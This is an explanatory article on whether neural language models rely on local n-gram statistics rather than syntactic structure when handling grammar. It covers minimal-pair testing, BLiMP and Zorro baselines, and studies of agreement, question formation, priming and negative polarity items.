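# Do neural language models rely on n-gram statistics instead of syntax, and how can that reliance be detected?

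## Background: how nearby words can stand in for grammar

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The simplest kind, the n-gram model, gets its probabilities by counting how often each word followed the previous one, two or three words in a large body of text. Neural language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn the same task from similar text without storing these counts, and they rarely make grammatical mistakes.

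Linguists describe grammar in terms of phrases nested inside phrases. But many grammatical choices can be made correctly by picking the word that most often follows the preceding few, and a network trained to predict words may have learned to do only that. Such a network would look grammatical on ordinary text but make mistakes on less common sentences where the nearby words point to the wrong form. Since about 2016, computational linguists have tried to find out how much of networks' apparent grammar comes from relying on nearby words.

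### N-gram models and sparse counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent words. "The cabinet" is a bigram (n = 2) and "the cabinet is" a trigram (n = 3). An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the basic estimate as a ratio of two counts. If C stands for the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text, the bigram and trigram probabilities of "is" are:

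P(is | cabinet) = C(cabinet is) / C(cabinet)

P(is | the cabinet) = C(the cabinet is) / C(the cabinet)

Jurafsky and Martin's worked example uses 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Such counts reflect some grammar. They point out that the word after "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective, and the word after "to" is usually a verb. The model has no categories for nouns and verbs, but its counts still favour the right kind of word.

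Longer contexts should give better predictions, but most long sequences never occur in any given text. Even short ones are often missing. The textbook prints the counts for eight words that go well together, and half of the 64 possible pairs have a count of zero. A sequence with a zero count gets zero probability, and so does any sentence that contains it. Language models are usually scored by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. A word's surprisal is its negative log probability in its context, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A word with zero probability has infinite surprisal, so a single one makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite.

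Smoothing methods move some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count, which badly distorts the common cases. In the restaurant data, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word probabilities. Backoff uses a shorter context when the full one has no count. In "stupid backoff", if the full sequence occurred, a word's score is the count of that sequence divided by the count of its context. Otherwise the model drops the earliest word of the context and tries again, multiplying the result by 0.4 for each word dropped. It does this separately for every candidate word. The scores do not add up to one, but they can still be used to compare two words.

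### Agreement and hierarchical structure

A present-tense English verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In short sentences, this looks like a rule about neighbouring words. The standard counterexample is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where a singular noun stands directly before a plural verb. The subject is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", which takes its number from its head, "keys". "Cabinet" belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject and does not affect the verb's form. Bracketing the phrases gives ((the keys) (to (the cabinet))) are. This nesting of phrases is called hierarchical structure, and the agreement rule depends on it. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) gives an example with one more layer, "The kid near the toys in the boxes is tired", where two plural nouns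 precede the verb and neither affects it. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" or "boxes" an attractor when it stands between the subject's head and the verb and differs from the head in number.

The subject can also be any distance from its verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which prompted much of the later work, cites a sentence that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Since speakers can always add more words between the subject and the verb, no n-gram model with a fixed n can capture agreement in general.

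But agreement is only an outward sign of structure. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) separates abstract syntactic structure from the devices a language uses to mark it. English marks the subject of "the dog chased the cat" mainly by word order. Finnish uses case endings, and the words can move freely. The marking can also leave the structure ambiguous, as in "she saw the man with the telescope", which has one word order but two possible groupings. A network that always chooses the right verb form has therefore learned to handle one English marking device, and it might do so with much less than a full analysis of the sentence.

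### Turning grammar into a comparison of probabilities

Most researchers test a model's grammar by comparing probabilities. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical would also test how well it interprets the question. Researchers build a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For the cabinet sentence, with C now standing for the context "the keys to the cabinet", the test is whether P(are | C) is greater than P(is | C). Kulmizev and Nivre describe the full design, which adds the reverse case, in which "is" must be more probable than "are" after "the key to the cabinets". A model that always gave "are" the higher probability would pass the first test but fail the second. When the error does not depend on a single word, researchers compare the probabilities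 of whole sentences. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark, consists of 67,000 English minimal pairs in 67 sets of 1,000.

An n-gram model can take the same test. Suppose its training text gave the following counts, all of them invented for illustration.

| Context | Times in the text | Next word is "is" | Next word is "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys to the cabinet | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| to the cabinet | 150 | 0 | 0 |
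| the cabinet | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| cabinet | 5,000 | 200 | 10 |

A trigram model predicts the verb from only the two preceding words, "the cabinet". It scores "is" at 100/2,000, or 0.05. "The cabinet are" never occurs, so the model backs off to "cabinet are", which occurs ten times (perhaps in phrases like "members of his cabinet are"), and scores "are" at 0.4 × 10/5,000, or 0.0008. The model fails because it scores "is" about 60 times higher than "are".

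A 5-gram model predicts from the previous four words, which now include "keys". But neither "is" nor "are" ever followed "keys to the cabinet" or "to the cabinet" in this text. The model therefore drops "keys" and "to" and uses the trigram scores, multiplying each by 0.4 twice. This gives 0.008 for "is" and 0.000128 for "are", the same ratio as before. The informative word, "keys", makes no difference because both of the five-word counts that include it are zero.

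If one of the four occurrences of "keys to the cabinet" had continued with "are", the score for "are" would have been 1/4 and the model would have passed. But it would have passed only by storing that string, and it could still fail on "the keys to the cupboard". Such matches are more common in larger training texts. Jurafsky and Martin mention a project, infini-gram, that counts sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Papers on agreement have used the cabinet sentence for so long that a large collection of web text very probably contains it, so passing on a well-known example like this is weak evidence that a model uses syntax.

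### Three ways to choose the verb

A recurrent neural network reads a sentence from left to right and updates a vector, a list of numbers that represents the words up to the current one, so it isn't limited to a fixed window of two or four words. The most common type in this literature, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control how much each new word changes the vector, which helps the network carry information across many words.

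Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use self-attention instead of keeping a single running record of earlier words. For each prediction, a transformer computes a weight for every earlier word in its input and combines the words' vectors using those weights. It can therefore draw directly on "keys" when it predicts the verb, regardless of the words in between.

*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* points out that neither design has a built-in preference for phrase structure over word order. A trained network could choose a verb in at least three ways. It could use local statistics, as the trigram model does. It could follow hierarchical structure and find the head of the subject. Or it could apply a linear rule, which depends only on word order, such as "agree with the most recent noun" or "agree with the first noun".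 A linear rule can reach across any number of words without using phrases, so a model that handles long distances correctly is not an n-gram model but may still not be using syntax. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in a review titled *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, report evidence that LSTMs give undue weight to the first noun of a sentence even when it is not the head of the subject.

The four made-up sentence beginnings below show where the strategies predict different words. The column for local statistics assumes a model that uses only the previous two words and was trained on ordinary English text.

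| Beginning of sentence | Local statistics | Most recent noun | First noun | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys … | are | are | are | are |
| The keys that fell down … | little to go on | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | is | is | are | are |
| Near the cabinets, the key … | is | is | are | is |

The plain sentence can't show which strategy a model uses, since every strategy gives the right answer. If the model gets the cabinet sentence right, that rules out local statistics and the most recent noun, but the model could still be relying on the first noun. Excluding all the shortcuts takes several kinds of sentence.

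McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, apply this reasoning to training data as well. Because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, they trained networks on examples that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule, then tested them on examples where the two rules give different results. One task turns statements into questions. For "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary and gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) uses the same design for verb agreement. Examples are ambiguous when the subject and the most recent noun have the same number, so only examples where the two nouns differ in number can show which rule a model has learned.

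Most cases in ordinary text are ambiguous. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM that received only the nouns before the verb, in order. On sentences from Wikipedia, it chose the wrong number for the verb in 4 to 5% of cases. About 95% of English agreement therefore requires no syntax beyond the sequence of nouns. A high average score on natural sentences is thus compatible with every column of the table.

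### Why probability is not grammaticality

Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a grammatical sentence that nobody was likely to say. If good sentences can be improbable and bad ones probable, it needs an argument to show that probabilities can reveal grammar at all. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, supply one. They treat every string in a body of text as the product of a message m, which the writer wanted to convey, and a variable g, which records whether the writer put it into words correctly. The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages and both values of g:

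P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

If each message has one grammatical wording, errors are rare, and the chance of an error varies little from message to message, then under some further assumptions the log probability of a grammatical sentence is close to log P(m), the log probability of its message. An ungrammatical sentence one error away has a log probability of roughly log P(m) + log ε plus a constant, where ε is the small probability of making an error. Comparing the two sentences as a minimal pair is justified because subtracting one log probability from the other removes log P(m) and leaves only the effect of the error.

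When two strings are not paired to share a message, differences in meaning can affect their probabilities more than differences in grammar. Hu and colleagues combined "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings and measured the surprisal of each with GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and the ungrammatical string's similarity to "The moon emerges" raises its probability.

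The analysis predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, and that the gap between them should track the gap in human acceptability ratings. Both predictions held in English and Chinese. The first was tested on about 277,000 pairs, and the second on pairs drawn from about 2,100 whose sentences people had rated individually. The link to human ratings should also weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning, which it did in English but not clearly in Chinese.

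Hu and colleagues also tested a prediction about sentences outside their pairs. They pooled all the English sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability alone, with poor results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, neither GPT-2 nor the much larger Llama-3-70B scored above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The same models were right on about 80% of the pairs.

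The linguist Evelina Leivada and her colleagues had counted this kind of overlap against the models. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues answer that the overlap follows from what a string probability is, because a model that predicts text well has to give likely messages high probability even when they contain errors. This seems right as a defence of minimal pairs against the demand for a single cut-off.

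Comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair controls for their message but not for n-gram statistics. In the cabinet pair, every word before the verb is the same, so the test compares P(are | C) with P(is | C), where C is the shared context. A trigram model can make the same comparison using only "the cabinet". A minimal pair can therefore show that a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical form, but not how it came to do so.

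### Sufficiency, resemblance and reliance

Studies of that question support claims of very different strength, and the literature does not always distinguish them. One such claim is sufficiency, which means that an n-gram model or a linear rule could pass the test. The network that received only nouns is an example. Another is *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021), which reached high accuracy on a French agreement task with simple surface heuristics. Such results expose a weakness in the test, but a neural model that passes it may or may not be using the shortcut.

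Resemblance means that a neural model's predictions are similar to those of an n-gram model. This is a correlation, and some of it is inevitable because both kinds of model learn from text in which "is" often follows "the cabinet", so any two competent predictors will agree there, however they work. Reliance is causal, meaning that the model's prediction would change if the local statistics changed and the structure of the sentence stayed the same.

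Simple baselines can show only whether n-gram statistics are enough to pass a test of grammar. Comparisons with n-gram probabilities on ordinary text measure how closely a model's predictions resemble those statistics. Most training histories, in which researchers repeat a measurement on copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, also measure resemblance.

Test sentences with attractors come closer to measuring reliance on n-gram statistics. Replacing "the keys to the cabinet" with "the keys to the cabinets" keeps the structure but reverses which verb form the nearby words favor, and Linzen and colleagues found that errors increased with attractors. However, the swap also changes the number of the most recent noun, so a model that matched the verb to that noun would make the same errors. Training experiments can avoid this confusion because the researcher changes the n-gram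 counts, for instance by removing certain sentences from the training text, and then gives the retrained model the same test.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, warns that strong test performance does not necessarily imply linguistic competence, and that decoding a linguistic feature from a network does not show that the network uses it. To decode a feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict it from the network's internal activity. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers erased such information from a model and measured the effect on its predictions. Erasing information that a probe could easily read did not always change the predictions much.

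Causal claims therefore need an intervention. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies causal mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement in transformers. In this method, the experimenter changes the activity of chosen parts of the network and records how the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms change. If the probabilities shift, those parts help to choose the verb form. To show that the model relies on n-grams, the experimenter would also have to show that those parts contribute local word statistics rather than information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

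## Grammar tests that n-gram models and simple rules can pass

If an n-gram model passes a grammar test, a neural network's high score on the same test is weak evidence that the network uses syntax. Researchers have run n-gram models on several well-known grammar tests, and on some of them the n-gram model did nearly as well as the neural networks, or better.

### Yes/no questions

The check predates today's language models and came from a dispute about how children learn grammar. To turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Children do not seem to go through a stage of moving the first "is" instead, which would give "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" Chomsky argued that a person could live for years without hearing a sentence that shows which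 "is" to move, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen (2005) answered that ordinary speech to children contains indirect statistical evidence for the right form. They trained a bigram model on about 10,000 sentences that mothers had spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months. None of the sentences was a question of this kind. They then wrote 100 pairs of new questions, each with one correct and one incorrect version. The model gave the correct version the higher probability in 96 pairs. An earlier conference paper, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, had reported 95% for bigrams and 92% for trigrams.

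Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, set out to find which word pairs produced this success. They repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of their own, and the bigram model got 87 right. One of their pairs was:

- Is the little boy who is crying hurt?
- Is the little boy who crying is hurt?

The two versions share most of their bigrams and differ in only three. The model computes the probability of each by interpolation, averaging the bigram estimate with the overall frequency of the second word. If N is the number of words in the training text, then:

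P(is | who) = 0.5 × C(who is) / C(who) + 0.5 × C(is) / N

The table gives both terms for each of the six bigrams, all multiplied by the same constant to make them readable.

| Version | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 127.66 + 7.18 | is crying: 0 + 0.04 | crying hurt: 0 + 0.03 |
| Incorrect | who crying: 0 + 0.04 | crying is: 0 + 7.18 | is hurt: 0 + 0.03 |

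Of the six bigrams, only "who is" occurs in the training text, so the probabilities of the other five depend only on their second word. This means "is crying" and "who crying" have the same value and cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The correct question is about 19 times more probable solely because "who is" has a value of 134.84 and "crying is" has a value of 7.18.

Every correct question in the experiment contains "who is" or "that is" in a relative clause, because Reali and Christiansen built all their pairs on one template. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 successes to these two bigrams. In the training text, all 12 cases of "who is" were in questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" were in sentences such as "That is a rose". None was in a relative clause. The model chose the right questions because English happens to use "who" and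 "that" both in relative clauses and in these simpler sentences.

To confirm this, Kam and colleagues marked the "who" and "that" of relative clauses as separate words, and successes fell from 87 to 18. They also tested other types of question that follow the same grammatical rule.

| Questions tested | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Relative "who" and "that" marked as separate words | 18 | 36 | 46 |
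| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch questions that move the main verb | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

The wagon question shows how a tie happens. The correct version contains "sister is", "is pushing" and "pushing red", and the incorrect version contains "sister pushing", "pushing is" and "is red". None of these six word pairs occurs in the training text, so each version gets its probability from the same three individual words, "is", "pushing" and "red", and the two products are equal.

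The ties make some of these scores look worse than they are. If a coin toss settled them, the model would get 60% of the wagon questions right, a little better than chance, but only about 41% of the questions with marked pronouns. The model comes close to following the rule only in the first row.

Reali and Christiansen had also tested a trigram model and a small neural network, but only on the original type of question, so those successes could have the same source. Kam and colleagues also caution that the bigram model's failure on the other types does not prove that a stronger statistical model would fail, or that grammar is innate. Their method can still be used on any set of minimal pairs, by listing the word sequences that differ between the two versions and checking whether a common one always appears in the correct version.

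### Priming with scrambled sentences

More elaborate experiments can have the same weakness. People process a sentence more easily after reading several others with the same structure, an effect called priming. In 2019, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen looked for priming in LSTMs. They trained 75 networks on Wikipedia text and measured their surprisal on seven types of sentence. Then they trained each network a little further on 20 sentences of one type and measured its surprisal again.

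Five of the types each contained a different kind of relative clause. For example, the cake is the object of "baked" in "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", while the baker is the subject of "baked" in "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers". The other two types had similar words but used coordination instead of a relative clause. Surprisal fell most when the test sentences were of the same type as the 20 extra training sentences, which Prasad and her colleagues took as evidence that the networks represented the structures.

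Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, suspected two simpler causes. One was word order, since sentences like the one about the cake often contain "that the", while sentences like the one about the baker need not. The other was vocabulary. Because the sentences all had to make sense, the verbs that fit one type probably occur in similar contexts elsewhere, and a network could respond to that similarity.

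To test for word order, they repeated the experiment with n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. The drop in surprisal differed significantly between same-type and different-type sentences for six of the seven types, and the difference was in the predicted direction for five of those six. To test for vocabulary, they returned to the original LSTMs and removed the structure of each extra training sentence by shuffling its words, but left the test sentences in normal order. Six of the seven types showed a significantly larger drop for sentences of the same type.

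The two models also failed on different types. The n-gram models showed the reverse effect for only one type, and that type had the largest relative effect in the LSTMs with scrambled sentences. When Kodner and Gupta grouped the types into relative clauses and coordination, the n-gram models showed priming only for coordination, and the scrambled-sentence LSTMs showed it only for relative clauses.

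Both effects were smaller than in the original study by Prasad and her colleagues. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and vocabulary together explain the larger effect in normally trained LSTMs, but they did not build a model that combined the two, so syntax could still account for part of it. They make a stronger case against the original study's criterion, which counted any significant difference as a success, regardless of its size. By that standard, a model that uses only four-word sequences would also count as representing relative clauses.

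### A 5-gram model on BLiMP

*BLiMP* covers far more of English grammar than either of these experiments. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote a template for each of its 67 sets of sentence pairs, and a program filled the templates with words from a list of more than 3,000. The two sentences in a pair differ by at most one vocabulary item or in word order. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but then both sentences in the pair are odd. When 20 people judged a sample from each set, the majority agreed with the intended answer in 96.4% of cases, and individuals agreed in 88.6%.

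From the start, the benchmark included a baseline 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news text. The table compares this model's accuracy on the 12 groups of constructions with that of GPT-2, individual people, and an LSTM trained on 83 million words of Wikipedia. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Construction | Example (right / wrong) | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
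| Irregular verb forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Reference of pronouns | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
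| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Question words and gaps | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
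| Agreement of reflexives | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Ellipsis | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| All 67 sets | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model does best where the error is visible in two or three neighbouring words, as in "Aaron broken the", and badly where the informative word is further away or the sequence is rare. Adding an adjective between determiner and noun, as in changing "Ron saw that man" to "Ron saw that nice man", lowers its accuracy by 35 points on average, while the neural models lose only 3 to 5.

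Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the 5-gram model's low overall score that local word statistics alone are probably not enough to solve BLiMP. This holds for the benchmark as a whole but not for every part of it. On the tests of limits on forming questions, the 5-gram model beats the LSTM by more than ten points, although the LSTM scores below chance there.

Averages can also combine very different test sets. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, examine the six sets on subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the verb directly follows its subject, and the 5-gram model scores only slightly below the neural models. In the other two, another noun separates the subject from the verb, and the 5-gram model scores far below chance, so only these two sets can show that a network has learned anything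 beyond short sequences.

In both of these sets, the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a network could pass with the linear rule of matching the verb to the first noun. Passing them therefore doesn't show that a network uses syntax, even though n-gram models score low on them.

### Word sequences, word classes and hand-written rules

These gaps matter because BLiMP is still the usual test for small models trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) lists nine such studies and competition rounds. Six use BLiMP, and one uses PoSH-Bench, a newer benchmark that includes n-gram models for comparison. Some researchers treat a good score by a small model as a kind of existence proof that a learner without innate grammar can acquire the knowledge the test measures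 from no more input than a child gets. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that the proof works only if a model cannot pass the test without that knowledge.

They examined BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. Unlike the models described so far, it predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Its developers also built a benchmark for it called Zorro, which has 23 sets of minimal pairs that resemble BLiMP's but use words that children know.

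Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one using the words themselves and the other using only their parts of speech, so that "the boy sleeps" became determiner, noun, verb. The second model can treat a new sentence like a familiar one if the word classes come in the same order, which reduces the problem of sparse counts, but it still covers only five positions at a time.

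| | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, average accuracy (%) | 78.91 | 63.44 | 57.59 | 93.97 |
| BLiMP, average accuracy (%) | 60.72 | 50.72 | 37.93 | 84.35 |

BabyBERTa has the higher average on both benchmarks, but at least one of the two 5-gram models beats it on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and 23 of BLiMP's 67. These figures come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives 21 BLiMP sets, and a Zorro score of 78.91% for the word 5-gram model instead of the table's 63.44%. The table's Zorro score is more likely correct, because 78.91% is BabyBERTa's average.

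The correction weakens one of the paper's arguments. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues call Zorro the easier benchmark partly because they give the word model's score on it as 78.91%, far above the 60.5% they quote for the news-trained 5-gram model on BLiMP. With the table's figure, the difference shrinks from 18 points to 3. Their view still has support, because an n-gram model wins on about half of Zorro's sets but only about a third of BLiMP's.

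A model can also beat BabyBERTa and still fail the test. On one BLiMP set about quantifiers, the part-of-speech model scores 36% and BabyBERTa 35.7%, both well below chance. The part-of-speech model's average on BLiMP is probably low because some sentence pairs differ only in words with the same part of speech, such as "himself" and "herself", so the model gives both sentences the same probability.

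As a third measure, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues count a pair as solved if either 5-gram model gets it right, which gives 83.43% on Zorro and 68.32% on BLiMP. They see the high Zorro figure as a further sign that surface patterns are enough to pass the test. But two models guessing independently at random would solve 75% of pairs by this measure, so it adds little evidence.

The hand-written rules show how regular the templates are. In one Zorro set, the verb must agree with a subject that is separated from it by a prepositional phrase, as in "the lie on the foot is flat". Both 5-gram models score exactly 50%, but a rule gets 98.4% right by accepting a sentence if two conditions are both true or both false: the second word ends in "s", and the third word from the end, counting the full stop, is "are", "were" or "do". It fails only on plurals such as "feet" and "children". Another rule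 solves a whole set about question formation by accepting whichever sentence has "the" as its third-last word. For reflexives in BLiMP, a rule that counts the words ending in "s" and accepts an even number gets about 80%. For example, it accepts "Many girls insulted themselves", which has two such words, and rejects "Many girls insulted herself", which has one.

Rules of this kind solve 14 sets perfectly in each benchmark, but the ones that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tried score close to chance on the two BLiMP sets with a noun between subject and verb. Their claim that a first-noun rule would pass these two sets is sound, but they infer it from how the sentences are built and did not measure it. Applying the rule would also require knowing which nouns are plural.

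### What a high baseline leaves open

A rule written by someone who has seen the answers is different evidence from an n-gram model trained on ordinary text. The rule of accepting sentences whose third-last word is "the" shows that the template is too uniform. BabyBERTa probably did not learn this rule, since nothing in speech to children would lead a network to it. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that it did, but they think it is hard to rule out that networks have learned something similar. They note that most speech to children is simple enough for shallow patterns to handle, and that "himself" nearly always follows "he" and a single male noun.

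An n-gram model is a more realistic alternative because its counts come from the text the network was trained on. But a high n-gram score does not show that the network uses those counts. On the BLiMP sets about irregular verb forms, the 5-gram word model gets 99.4% right and BabyBERTa only 59.8%. If BabyBERTa relied on the sequences that the 5-gram model had counted, it should have done much better. On the Zorro sentences about prepositional phrases, BabyBERTa gets 72.85% right while the 5-gram models are at chance. There, BabyBERTa must be using more than five words of context or generalizing better over rare sequences, whether or not it is using syntax.

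A test that an n-gram model passes should therefore not count as evidence for or against a network's knowledge of syntax, and neither should the French agreement task that simple heuristics could solve. Researchers can drop such tests from the average or report them separately, and the remaining tests will measure that knowledge better.

### A trigram model on linguists' own examples

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend replacing templates with sentences that linguists wrote to test theories of grammar. The LI-Adger dataset contains 519 sentence types, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a textbook by David Adger. Each type has eight versions with different words, and people have rated each sentence individually. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues formed 2,391 minimal pairs from these sentences.

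The members of a pair can differ in length. "It seems that Melissa is happy" has six words and the ungrammatical "Melissa seems that is happy" has five. Every extra word lowers the probability of a sentence, and so does every rare word. A measure called the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log P₁(s)) / |s|

P(s) is the probability the model assigns to sentence s. P₁(s) is the product of the frequencies of its words, which ignores their order, and |s| is the number of words. SLOR therefore measures how much context raises the sentence's log probability per word.

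Suppose, with invented numbers, that log P is −30 for the correct sentence about Melissa and −29 for the incorrect one, which lacks the word "it". The incorrect sentence then has the higher raw probability. If log P₁ is −40 for the correct sentence and −36 for the incorrect one, their SLOR values are (−30 + 40)/6 ≈ 1.67 and (−29 + 36)/5 = 1.4, so the correct sentence has the higher SLOR.

A trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well on the 2,391 pairs as the BabyBERTa models, and nearly as well as RoBERTa, a larger transformer trained on 10 million words. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues remark that, by the logic of the existence proof, the trigram model would be as good a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa.

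The comparison favored the trigram model, which learned from 100 million words of British English, about 20 times as much text as the BabyBERTa trained on speech to children. The trigram model also had the benefit of SLOR, which the transformers did not. The result shows that tests with better sentences still need a baseline, but not that transformers and trigram models learn equally well.

On the same dataset, BabyBERTa's scores across sentence types correlate very highly with the trigram model's raw log probabilities, which Vázquez Martínez and colleagues regard as a reason for suspicion. But the correlation is very low when the trigram model is scored with SLOR, which removes the effects of sentence length and word frequency. Much of the high correlation may therefore come from those two factors rather than from shared knowledge of three-word sequences.

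Human ratings were also more consistent than the models' scores. Ratings of the eight versions of a sentence type varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. The trigram model was closest to people when scored with raw log probability (0.331) and furthest from them when scored with SLOR (0.599). A match with human behaviour on one measure can therefore depend on a scoring choice unrelated to grammar.

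### Sorting test items by what an n-gram model gets right

Looking at individual pairs is more informative. In *BLiMPPI*, a multilingual benchmark, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) do this for negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a similar context. They made 12,866 minimal pairs by altering sentences from existing collections of text in 33 languages. For example, removing "not" from "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

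Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language on text equivalent to a gigabyte of English. The models averaged 63.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the example, "not" is four words before "anymore", so both words just fit in a 5-gram. They would not fit with one more word between them, and the accuracy of the n-gram models does fall as the distance grows.

Scores vary widely around the average, with English at 62.3%, Finnish at 89.5% and Persian at 34.1%. Part of the variation comes from how the languages mark negation and how the pairs were made. In Turkish and Persian, negation is part of the verb, so a model that counts whole words must have seen that particular negated verb. For Finnish, Güven and colleagues kept the negation and replaced the polarity item with an ordinary word such as "someone", which produces sequences that rarely occur. The highest score, 92.3% for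 Hungarian, and the lowest, 32.6% for Norwegian Bokmål, are less reliable because they are based on only 13 and 43 pairs, respectively.

They then divided the pairs into those that the 5-gram model got right and those that it got wrong, and tested 12 multilingual transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The transformers averaged 94.5% on the first group and 87.7% on the second. Of the factors that Güven and colleagues examined, this division best predicted where the transformers would make mistakes. The gap between the two groups shrank with model size in every family. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 13.1 points at 1 billion parameters to 2.8 points at 27 billion.

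Reliance on local statistics would produce this gap, but other causes could too. Pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong tend to have a longer distance between the negation and the polarity item, and long distances may be difficult for any model. Rare words and unusual sentences could also make both kinds of model fail. The gap is therefore evidence that the neural model behaves like an n-gram model, but it does not establish that the neural model relies on local statistics.

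The largest Gemma 3 model chose the grammatical sentence in 96.1% of the pairs where the 5-gram model chose the ungrammatical one, so it cannot have made those choices by following the 5-gram model's probabilities. An overall baseline of 63.2% is not enough to establish this, because it does not show whether the two models succeed on the same pairs.

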